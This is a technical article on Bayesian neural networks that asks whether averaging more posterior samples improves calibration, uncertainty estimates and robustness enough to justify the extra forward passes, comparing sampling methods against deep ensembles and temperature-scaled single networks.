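# Do more posterior samples make Bayesian neural networks robust enough to justify their inference cost?

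## How a Bayesian neural network predicts, and what robustness and cost mean here

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of a single value for each. To make a prediction, a practitioner normally draws many complete sets of weights from that distribution, runs the network once with each set, and averages the outputs. The average should give better probabilities than a single network, and disagreement among the runs should signal that an input is unlike the training data. But each draw normally requires another run, so a system that averages 100 draws needs about 100 times as much computation as an ordinary network to classify each image. A method that needs less computation may provide much the same benefit.

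### From one network to an average of many

An ordinary image classifier passes the pixels through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the labelled examples. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a point estimate, meaning a single value for each weight. A point estimate keeps no record of the alternatives, though many settings can fit the same training data about equally well and still give different predictions for a new image.

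A BNN keeps the alternatives and weights them by plausibility. One starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights that ignores the data, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $D$ for the training data. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ measures how well a given setting of the weights accounts for the training labels. The result, $p(\theta \mid D)$, is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. The denominator is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute for a network with millions of weights. Nearly every BNN in use therefore relies on an approximate posterior, usually written $q(\theta)$.

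The prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

The integral is the posterior predictive average. The sum estimates it from S posterior samples, each a complete set of weights. Each term takes one forward pass, which evaluates one network on the input. Averaging finitely many samples introduces a Monte Carlo error that shrinks as S grows. Drawing them from $q$ instead of the true posterior also introduces an approximation error, which increasing S doesn't reduce.

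Suppose that a photograph shows a cat, that the possible classes are cat, dog and fox, and that S is 3. The three sampled networks might give these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | cat |
| Sample B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | cat |
| Sample C | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | dog |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |

The last row is the BNN's prediction, a cat at 60 percent. Network A alone would give 90 percent, with no sign that the networks disagree, and network C alone would predict the wrong animal.

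A Bayesian neural network averages the predicted probabilities, not the weights. Because a network is nonlinear in its weights, averaging the three weight sets and running the resulting network once could give quite different probabilities.

### Where the samples come from

Methods for drawing posterior samples differ greatly in how much computation they need and how closely they follow the true posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) follows it most closely and needs the most computation. It builds a chain of weight settings. To extend the chain, it gives the current weights a random push, follows the slope of the posterior through many small steps, like a particle sliding over a landscape, and then applies an accept-or-reject test (the Metropolis–Hastings correction) that removes the error from the finite steps. A long enough chain yields samples from the exact posterior, but running one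 takes a great deal of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data, and they spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand weights, which is small by modern standards.

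Stochastic-gradient sampling reduces computation by estimating each gradient from a small random batch of the data. Izmailov and colleagues explain that this introduces bias, because these samplers leave out the accept-or-reject test and the noise from the batches distorts the distribution that the chain settles into. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who argue in *Position* for sampling over other approximations, hold that with small steps the bias is usually a lesser problem than bad starting points and too few samples. They also say that sampling now takes roughly as long as the ordinary training run that supplies the starting point, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long.

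Variational inference replaces the chain with a simpler distribution fitted to the posterior. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) give every weight a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and train both to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution and the posterior. To draw a sample, one takes standard normal noise $\epsilon$ for each weight and sets the weight to $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$. The model has only twice the parameters of an ordinary network, and one can draw any number of samples from it. However, more samples cannot make independent normal distributions match a posterior with several separate peaks.

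Monte Carlo dropout is simpler still. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on at prediction time, treat each random pattern of zeros as one posterior sample, and average the outputs. They derive this from variational inference in a related probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object to calling the result a posterior, because a posterior has to depend on the training data and practitioners often fix the dropout rate without using the data.

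The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) place a Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values. They set its width from the curvature of the training loss, so the Gaussian is narrower where the loss rises more steeply around a weight. The full curvature matrix has n² entries for n weights, so in practice practitioners keep only its diagonal, use a compact factorised form, or apply the method only to the last layer.

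### What sampling has to beat

A deep ensemble consists of M ordinary networks with the same design. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who offered the method as an alternative to BNNs, recommend M = 5 by default. Researchers have since disagreed about whether an ensemble is itself a BNN. Izmailov and colleagues see a natural Bayesian interpretation but say that ensembles represent only the peaks of the posterior, while Sommer and Rügamer accept them as a valid posterior approximation only in special cases. Either way, an ensemble of ten networks needs ten forward passes, as does a BNN that averages ten samples, so ensembles are the natural comparison.

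The other rival needs one pass. It is a single deterministic network, with or without temperature scaling, which divides all the logits $z$ by one positive number T before the softmax:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(z / T)$$

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. One chooses the T that best fits held-out labelled data, which takes a fraction of a second. Changing T never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property, and that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's output more uncertain. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used temperature scaling on a 110-layer network and cut the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points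 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A BNN should have to outperform temperature scaling before it is credited with better probabilities.

For most BNNs, the single network at the posterior mean is also a particularly informative baseline. With variational inference, this network has every weight set to its $\mu$. With dropout, it has the random zeros switched off and the weights scaled to compensate, which is how people ordinarily use a dropout network. With the Laplace approximation, it is the original trained network. This baseline shares the BNN's training and approximate posterior and lacks only the averaging, so the difference between their results shows the effect of the extra passes.

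### Three kinds of robustness

Writers on BNNs use "robust" for at least three properties, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, on inputs of the familiar kind. Of 100 predictions made at 80 percent confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

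$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

If 6,000 of 10,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 4,000 have 0.60 for both, the ECE is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.90), or 0.03. The measure is intuitive but easy to game. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless.

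Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score do not have this flaw. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. NLL is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For the cat photograph, the averaged prediction scores −ln 0.60, or 0.51, while networks A, B and C score 0.11, 0.29 and 1.90, with a mean of 0.76. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged prediction never scores worse than the mean of the individual scores, but it can score worse than the best single network, as it does here. The Brier score is the sum, over the classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest). For the averaged prediction that is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Ovadia and colleagues divide the sum by the number of classes,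 so scores from different papers may differ by that factor. They also note that NLL can put too much emphasis on very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

Distribution shift means that inputs differ from the training data, and it covers two situations. In the first, the correct label is still among the known classes, but a distortion such as blur, noise or rotation has changed the image. Ovadia and colleagues test 16 such distortions at five strengths each. Accuracy will fall, and ideally confidence falls with it, so NLL, Brier score and ECE still apply. In the second, the correct label is not among the known classes, as when a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number. No prediction can be right, so the model should flag the input, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

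An alarm needs a score of uncertainty. The commonest is predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

Predictive entropy is zero for a fully confident prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Feng and colleagues use a standard decomposition that splits it into two parts. The first is the average entropy of the individual sampled networks' predictions, which reflects how ambiguous the image is under each network. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much the predictions differ between networks. For the cat photograph, the predictive entropy is 0.90 and the networks' own entropies average 0.66, so the mutual information is 0.24. If all three networks had returned 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the predictive entropy would have been the same and the mutual information zero.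 Mutual information is always zero for a single deterministic network, so it is useful as a signal only when there are several networks. Whether it detects unfamiliar inputs better than predictive entropy has to be tested by experiment.

The usual metric for such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC even if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

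Adversarial robustness is different in kind, because somebody is choosing the input in order to cause a mistake. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person would see no difference, yet the network misclassifies it. The usual rule of the game lets the attacker change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ (here a size limit, and no longer the noise of the variational sampler). The attacker knows the weights and can compute how the loss responds to every pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once, moving every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

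$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\bigr)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. Standard settings are 10, 20 and 40 steps. PGD is much stronger than a single-step attack because the direction that raises the loss at the original image may work poorly once the image has changed.

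A BNN averages the predictions of several networks, so the appropriate target for an attacker is the loss of the averaged prediction. An attack on that loss is called an expected-prediction attack. Some studies instead average the gradients of the separate networks' losses, which Feng and colleagues describe as a weaker attack for the usual loss functions. Tests measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. This metric calls for more caution than the others because a weak attack leaves it high, so it is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a better attacker.

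### What a prediction costs

A BNN prediction takes S forward passes, compared with M for a deep ensemble and one for a single network. Memory use depends on where the samples come from. HMC and stochastic-gradient sampling produce S sets of weights, all of which must be stored. ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, has about 11.2 million weights, or about 45 megabytes at four bytes each, so 1,000 samples take up about 45 gigabytes. Variational inference stores one sampler, which takes up about 90 megabytes for the same network, and generates weights on demand. Monte Carlo dropout stores only the network itself.

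Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, depends on the hardware. Gal and Ghahramani say that the passes can all run at once, in the time of a single pass, because they do not depend on one another. This requires a machine with enough idle capacity. In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) timed a ResNet-18 with a Laplace approximation on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Thirty samples took 0.125 seconds per image, 136 took 0.566 and 200 took 0.813. That is about four milliseconds per sample, so in their set-up the wait grew in proportion to S. Even when parallel hardware shortens the wait, the total computation is still S times as large, and the extra passes occupy processors that could be classifying other images. Sommer and Rügamer, who favour sampling, concede that predictions from modern sampled BNNs can take up to 1,000 times as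 much computation as those of a plain network.

Inference cost is separate from training cost. The HMC experiments used 512 chips to produce the samples, which happens once, whereas inference cost recurs with every input for as long as the model is in service. Methods can rank quite differently on the two. An ensemble of five needs five full training runs, while a Laplace approximation needs one run plus a curvature calculation, yet predicting with five samples from the Laplace posterior takes about the same number of passes as predicting with the ensemble. Training accounts for most of the compute when a laboratory trains a model once and uses it a few thousand times, but inference accounts for most of it when a model classifies millions of images a day.

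Extra posterior samples are worthwhile only if they improve predictions more than the same number of forward passes would in another method. In an invented example, a temperature-scaled network reaches an NLL of 0.30 with one pass, a BNN reaches 0.27 with ten passes and 0.265 with 100, and a deep ensemble of ten networks reaches 0.25 with ten. The BNN's first ten passes improve on the single network by 0.03, and the next 90 add only 0.005. Taking 100 samples is not justified here, because the ensemble does better with ten passes, but a graph of the BNN alone would show only that its NLL keeps improving. Such a graph can also exaggerate the benefit of sampling if it begins at S = 1, where the BNN predicts with one random draw. That draw might be network C, with its "dog" prediction, which is easy to improve on. A fair comparison starts from the best prediction that any method can make with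 one forward pass.

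## What extra samples can and cannot repair

The error in a BNN's prediction has three parts, and only one of them depends on the number of samples. Write $\hat p_S$ for the average of S samples, $m$ for the average that infinitely many samples from the approximate posterior would give, $p^*$ for the average over the exact posterior, and $\pi$ for the true frequencies of the labels on inputs like this one. Then

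$$\hat p_S - \pi = (\hat p_S - m) + (m - p^*) + (p^* - \pi)$$

The first bracket is the Monte Carlo error, the second is the approximation error, and the third is the model error. Even the exact Bayesian prediction can be wrong, because the network design or the prior is unsuitable or there are too few training data. Suppose photographs like the one in the earlier example show cats 80 percent of the time, the exact posterior gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, the approximate posterior gives it 0.60, and ten samples average 0.55. Thousands more samples will move the prediction from 0.55 to 0.60, but no further.

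Bayes' rule does not protect against model error. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) illustrates this with two binomial models, like two coins with different biases, neither of which matches the real coin. A mixture of the two predicts best, yet minimizing the expected log-loss puts all the probability on the better single model. As data accumulate, a posterior similarly concentrates on the network weights that fit best, even where a mixture would predict better, so further samples from it are nearly identical.

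### How fast the sampling error shrinks

For the Brier score one can work out the effect of S exactly. Let $m_k$ and $v_k$ be the mean and variance, over posterior samples, of the probability that a sampled network gives to class k, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The error for class k is $(m_k - y_k) + (\hat p_k - m_k)$. When one squares this and takes the expectation, the cross term vanishes, because the sample average is right on average. The variance of an average of S independent draws is $v_k/S$, so

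$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k(\hat p_k - y_k)^2 = \sum_k (m_k - y_k)^2 + \frac{1}{S}\sum_k v_k$$

The first term on the right is the score of the exact average over the approximate posterior. The second is the penalty for stopping at S samples, which is 1/S of the penalty for using one. Averaging S samples therefore achieves a fraction 1 − 1/S of the total gain that averaging can give over one random sample.

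The cat photograph shows the rule at work. If networks A, B and C were the entire posterior, each equally likely, the variances would sum to 0.175 and the exact average would score 0.26:

| Samples (S) | Expected Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.435 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.295 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.278 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.262 | 99% |
| No limit | 0.260 | 100% |

Going from 10 samples to 100 takes 90 more forward passes and improves the score by 0.016. No number of samples can improve it by the remaining 0.26.

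The same arithmetic holds for deep ensembles. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) shows that the variance equals the gap between the Brier scores of a single network and an ensemble, and *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) shows that M networks improve on the squared error of their average member by (M − 1)/M times the sample variance. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks separately and scored every possible subset of them on 170 classification datasets. Four networks achieved about 85 percent of the gain of all eight, close to the 86 percent that the rule gives, (3/4)/(7/8). They used a logarithmic score, for which the rule is only approximate.

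Some authors nevertheless ask for far more samples. *Few-sample Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks with Arbitrary Nonlinearities* (2024) points out that the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √S, so reducing it to a tenth of a standard deviation takes at least 100 samples. This is consistent with the table because the Brier penalty depends on the square of the error in the probability, and so shrinks as 1/S rather than 1/√S. At 100 samples, the probability is still typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, but the penalty is 1 percent of its single-sample value.

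*Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig, 2022) reports a more alarming error of 0.18 with 100 samples. Kristiadi et al. compared sampled estimates of the average probability with nearly exact values from numerical integration, in a two-class problem with a normally distributed logit, and 0.18 was the largest error over a grid of means and variances. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error at 100 samples is at most 0.05, and an error of 0.18 is a rare extreme.

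NLL follows the same pattern approximately. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, expand the logarithm around the mean and find, for independent networks whose probability for the correct class has mean m and variance v and stays clear of zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}_S] \approx -\ln m + \frac{v}{2Sm^2}$$

With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty is 0.04/(2 × 0.36), or about 0.056 nats (units of natural logarithm), at S = 1. It falls to about 0.006 at S = 10 and 0.0006 at S = 100. The exact average scores 0.51 nats, so after ten samples the sampling penalty is about 1 percent of the total.

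The formula is less reliable when S is small and the samples disagree strongly. For networks A, B and C it gives a one-draw penalty of 0.15, but the true figure is 0.25, because the logarithm magnifies the effect of network C's very low probability for "cat". The formula is more accurate for averages over whole datasets. Lobacheva and colleagues trained dozens of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and fitted a power law in ensemble size to the NLL. The fitted exponent was slightly above the theoretical −1, so the penalty shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/S. They also found that even very large ensembles still benefit from temperature scaling. ECE follows no such law, so only measured curves can show how it changes with S. The next section covers those curves.

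### Random draws against the mean network

The 1 − 1/S rule measures improvement over a single random draw, but the fair one-pass baseline is the network at the posterior mean. A random draw adds noise to every weight of that network, which often makes it worse. When it does, part of the gain from averaging comes from removing the noise that sampling added.

Hülskamp and colleagues provide a clean measurement. Their networks learn from synthetic tables during pretraining and can then label the rows of a new table in a single pass. They fitted an independent normal distribution to each weight with IVON, a variational method, and compared the mean network with averages of random draws on the same 170 datasets. In terms of NLL, the results were:

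| Network size | Mean network | 1 draw | 8 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million weights | 0.4464 | 0.4558 | 0.4493 | 0.4489 |
| 2 million weights | 0.4463 | 0.4488 | 0.4470 | 0.4459 |
| 9 million weights | 0.4338 | 0.4360 | 0.4332 | 0.4329 |

For the largest network, NLL falls by 0.0031 between one draw and 64, but 0.0022 of this only offsets the increase from using a random draw instead of the mean network. For the smallest network, extra draws never fully offset this increase. At 64 draws, none of the three networks differs from its mean network by a statistically significant amount.

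Suppose one draw scores worse than the exact average by V, and the mean network scores worse than the exact average by D. Under the 1/S law, S draws score worse than the exact average by V/S, so they beat the mean network only when S exceeds V/D. If 64 draws stand in for the exact average, the largest network breaks even at about four draws. If the mean network is already as good as the exact average, as the smallest network's figures suggest, no number of draws will beat it.

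Whether averaging helps also depends on the data. On a different collection of 30 datasets, with at most 1,000 labelled training rows, averaging improved on the mean network by 0.2 to 2.5 percent, depending on the network's size. Eight draws gave nearly all of that gain. With 10,000 rows, more than the networks were pretrained on, the average was slightly worse than the mean network at both 8 and 64 draws.

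### How much there is to gain

The possible gain from averaging grows with the square of the disagreement among samples, so averaging adds almost nothing when the posterior stays close to one trained network. If the standard deviation in the NLL example were 0.02 instead of 0.2, infinitely many samples would improve on one draw by less than 0.0006 nats.

Disagreement between sampled networks measures only part of their error. Hülskamp and colleagues split the networks' average error into the variance of their predictions, which averaging removes, and a shared part, which remains in the averaged prediction. We can estimate the variance from the predictions alone, but not the shared part, because the networks may all agree on a wrong answer. Widening the posterior increases the variance, but it usually also makes each network worse, so the averaged prediction improves only if the variance grows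 by more than the networks' average error.

Networks trained from separate random starts tend to disagree usefully because they settle in different basins, or separate regions of low training loss, while a Gaussian around one trained network covers only one basin. In the experiments with up to 1,000 rows, deep ensembles improved on their average member by 1.7 to 3.1 percent. Samplers that started from the ensemble's members and explored around each basin added at most another 0.42 percent. The ensemble figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because an average member, like a random draw, is easy to beat. For full-size networks, the average member had an NLL of 0.3621, the best of the eight 0.3605 and the ensemble 0.3592, so picking the best network after the fact would have given just over half the ensemble's gain.

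Samples from one basin can help much more than this. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) started one sampling chain from each of several trained networks and compared single chains with the whole set on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. For a network of 61,706 weights, the average single network had an NLL of 0.361, a single chain 0.225 and a deep ensemble 0.227, so exploring one basin was as useful as training several networks. For a network of 7,452 weights, the figures were 0.725, 0.684 and 0.486, so the single chain achieved little of the deep ensemble's improvement. All the chains together did best in both cases, at 0.216 and 0.430. The benefit of exploring one basin evidently varies a great deal between networks, so one has to measure it.

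### Correlated samples

The 1 − 1/S rule assumes independent samples. Variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation supply them, but HMC and its relatives build each weight setting from the previous one, so neighbouring samples make similar predictions. The effective sample size corrects for this. If $\rho_t$ is the correlation between predictions t steps apart in the chain, then for a long chain

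$$S_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{S}{1 + 2\sum_{t \ge 1}\rho_t}$$

When the correlation shrinks by a constant factor ρ with each step, the effective sample size becomes S(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). A ρ of 0.82 cuts it to a tenth of S. This is realistic, as Sommer and colleagues note that earlier work with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of HMC, reports an effective size of around 10 percent, and they set the same target for their own sampler. At that rate, 50 samples reduce the Monte Carlo error only as much as five independent ones would, so they deliver 80 percent of the possible gain but require 50 forward passes.

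The obvious remedy is thinning, which keeps only every tenth or hundredth sample. Sommer and colleagues ran each chain for 10,000 steps after the warm-up and kept either 1,000 or 100 samples, reasoning that neighbouring ones are largely redundant. The remaining samples are closer to independent, so each forward pass adds more information. Sommer and Rügamer nonetheless object to thinning as a default because it discards good and redundant samples alike. They would rather store every sample on disk, which is cheap, and then compress the collection into a smaller, more informative set.

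A chain can have a high effective sample size without having covered the posterior. If it mixes well within one basin but never leaves, its average converges to the average over that basin. Bad starting points and overly large steps also shift the result. These faults are part of the approximation error, and running the same chain for longer may not fix them.

### How many samples each use needs

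Ten independent samples are usually enough for a good average score, but other uses can need many more.

Extra samples make the predicted label more stable when two classes are nearly tied. Suppose the exact average puts "cat" ahead of "dog" by 0.02, and the difference between the two probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.1 across samples. With ten samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.032, and the normal distribution gives a 26 percent chance that "dog" comes out ahead. With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.01 and the chance is about 2 percent. If the lead were 0.3, even one sample would give the wrong order only about once in 700 times. Near ties are uncommon in practice. On CIFAR-100, Denoodt and Hess found that 30 samples gave the same label as 1,000 samples for 98.4 percent of images, though 99.8 percent agreement took 136. Label changes between nearly tied classes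 barely affect accuracy if the probabilities are well calibrated, because the two classes are then almost equally likely to be correct. The changes matter when a system must give the same answer each time it receives the same input.

Mutual information, the measure of disagreement from the previous section, is too low on average when S is small. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that the expected shortfall equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the S-sample average from the exact one. When the samples don't differ too much, mutual information itself is about

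$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{v_k}{m_k}$$

a form that *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives for large training sets. The divergence has the same form with $v_k/S$ in place of $v_k$. The shortfall is therefore about 1/S of the true value, and the estimate is too low by a factor of about 1 − 1/S. If networks A, B and C were the whole posterior, the true mutual information would be 0.24, and two random draws would give 0.12 on average.

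Multiplying by S/(S − 1) is only a rough repair, and Christensen and colleagues warn that no universal correction factor exists. They instead use the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. It needs no further forward passes, but it can fail when S is small and the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Mutual information computed from S samples also cannot exceed the logarithm of S or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller, so with five samples it is at most 1.61 nats, even with 100 classes. If every input had the same proportional bias, the ranking of inputs would not change and neither would AUROC. But an alarm whose threshold was chosen with 50 samples would go off too rarely in a system that draws five.

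Rare events in the posterior require the most samples. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) observes that small ensembles systematically miss predictions from low-density regions, which distorts estimates of model uncertainty in particular. Sommer and Rügamer likewise say that estimating tail probabilities takes more samples than estimating the average prediction, and possibly different ones. Suppose 2 percent of the posterior's networks classify a medical scan as cancer, and a doctor wants to know that such networks exist. Ten independent samples would miss all of them 82 percent of the time, and 100 would miss them 13 percent of the time. Estimating the 2 percent with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 4,900 independent samples.

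### A better posterior instead of more samples

Kristiadi and colleagues tested whether drawing many samples can make up for a crude approximation of the posterior. They kept the body of a trained image classifier fixed and treated only its last layer as Bayesian. They compared 10,000 samples from a Laplace approximation with ten samples from HMC, under the same prior and likelihood. On Fashion-MNIST, the Laplace samples gave an ECE of 10.5 percent and an NLL of 0.311, against 3.4 percent and 0.275 for the HMC samples. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where ECE was 4.9 percent for Laplace and 4.2 percent for HMC, and NLL was 0.161 and 0.158. With 10,000 independent samples the Monte Carlo error is negligible, so the Laplace results reflect the Gaussian approximation's poor fit to the posterior, and more samples would not have improved them.

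Kristiadi and colleagues even found that a more accurate average over the wrong posterior can be worse than a crude one. A closed-form shortcut that ignores the correlations between logits reached an ECE of 3.3 percent on Fashion-MNIST from the same Laplace posterior. They attribute this to two errors that happen to partly cancel, since the shortcut errs towards overconfidence and the Gaussian towards underconfidence.

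Kristiadi and colleagues' remedy is to reshape the Laplace Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a chain of smooth, invertible functions with adjustable parameters that turns draws from a simple distribution into draws from a more complicated one. They train the flow to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reshaped distribution and the true posterior. To predict, they draw last-layer weights from the Gaussian, pass them through the flow and use the transformed weights. Training a flow of five functions took about 3.4 seconds per pass over the training data on a consumer graphics card, and 20 passes were enough.

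The next table shows NLL, with ECE as a percentage in brackets. The Laplace and refined posteriors used 20 samples per prediction, and HMC used 600.

| Dataset | Laplace | Refined, five functions | HMC | Single network, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3076 (11.1) | 0.2699 (3.2) | 0.2699 (3.4) | 0.2694 (3.2) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1672 (9.8) | 0.1582 (4.3) | 0.1581 (4.3) | 0.1545 (6.0) |
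| CIFAR-100 | 0.9865 (9.7) | 0.9073 (4.5) | 0.8849 (4.6) | 0.9155 (8.9) |

With 20 samples, the refined posterior matches 600 HMC samples on the first two datasets and closes most of the gap on the third. This is strong evidence that the shape of the posterior matters more than S once S is moderately large. Refinement may not account for the whole improvement on CIFAR-10, because the Laplace posterior already reached 0.161 there in the earlier test, with more samples and a different prior. The last column shows that temperature scaling, with a single pass, equals or beats the refined posterior's NLL on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and is clearly worse only on CIFAR-100.

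Getting closer to the exact posterior did not always improve the detection of unfamiliar images. At a true-positive rate of 95 percent, refinement lowered the average false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 49.2 to 46.8 percent but raised it on Fashion-MNIST from about 80 to 82 percent. HMC's rate on Fashion-MNIST was also about 82 percent, so the exact posterior was a slightly worse detector there than the crude Gaussian, and the problem was in the model.

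Refinement is much harder when every layer is Bayesian, because the flow must then reshape a distribution over all the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST with a small network of 50 hidden units. The Laplace approximation had an NLL of 0.360, and HMC had 0.291. Refining the Laplace approximation with a flow of 30 functions lowered its NLL to 0.343, closing only about a quarter of the gap.

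## Calibration as the number of samples grows

### How averaging changes confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability that it gives to its top class. Averaging cannot raise this above the mean confidence of the sampled networks, because

$$\max_k \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p_k(\theta_s) \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \max_k p_k(\theta_s)$$

The two sides are equal exactly when all the networks share a top class. For the cat photograph, the three networks' confidences are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.77, while the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.60. The difference arises entirely because network C's top class is "dog".

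Confidence also tends to fall as S grows. Leaving out each of S + 1 samples in turn gives S + 1 averages over S samples each, and the mean of these averages is the average of the full set. By the same inequality, expected confidence is no higher with S + 1 samples than with S. Accuracy usually rises a little. If the sampled networks are overconfident, as modern networks often are, extra samples first bring confidence closer to accuracy. But if the networks disagree strongly, confidence can fall below accuracy, making the averaged prediction underconfident.

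Suppose each sampled network has a mean confidence of 85 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent, and that averaging many of them lowers confidence to 76 percent and raises accuracy to 82 percent. The predictions go from five points overconfident to six points underconfident. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so it would rise slightly even though accuracy, and probably NLL, had improved. If the sampled networks had been perfectly calibrated, averaging could only have made the combined predictions underconfident.

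Temperature scaling can correct underconfidence too. It raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 0.5, the averaged probability of 0.60 for "cat" becomes 0.78.

### Experiments that vary the number of samples

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrated Adaptation*, varied S on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They left those weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights for one task. Only the adapter is Bayesian, with a Laplace approximation for its posterior. The task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The results are means over five training seeds:

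| Samples (S) | ECE | NLL | Selective-prediction AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.412 | 0.791 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.398 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.389 | 0.819 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.385 | 0.821 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.384 | 0.822 |
| 50 | 0.026 | 0.383 | 0.822 |

In selective prediction, a system answers the cases it is sure of and refers the rest to a person. The AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.

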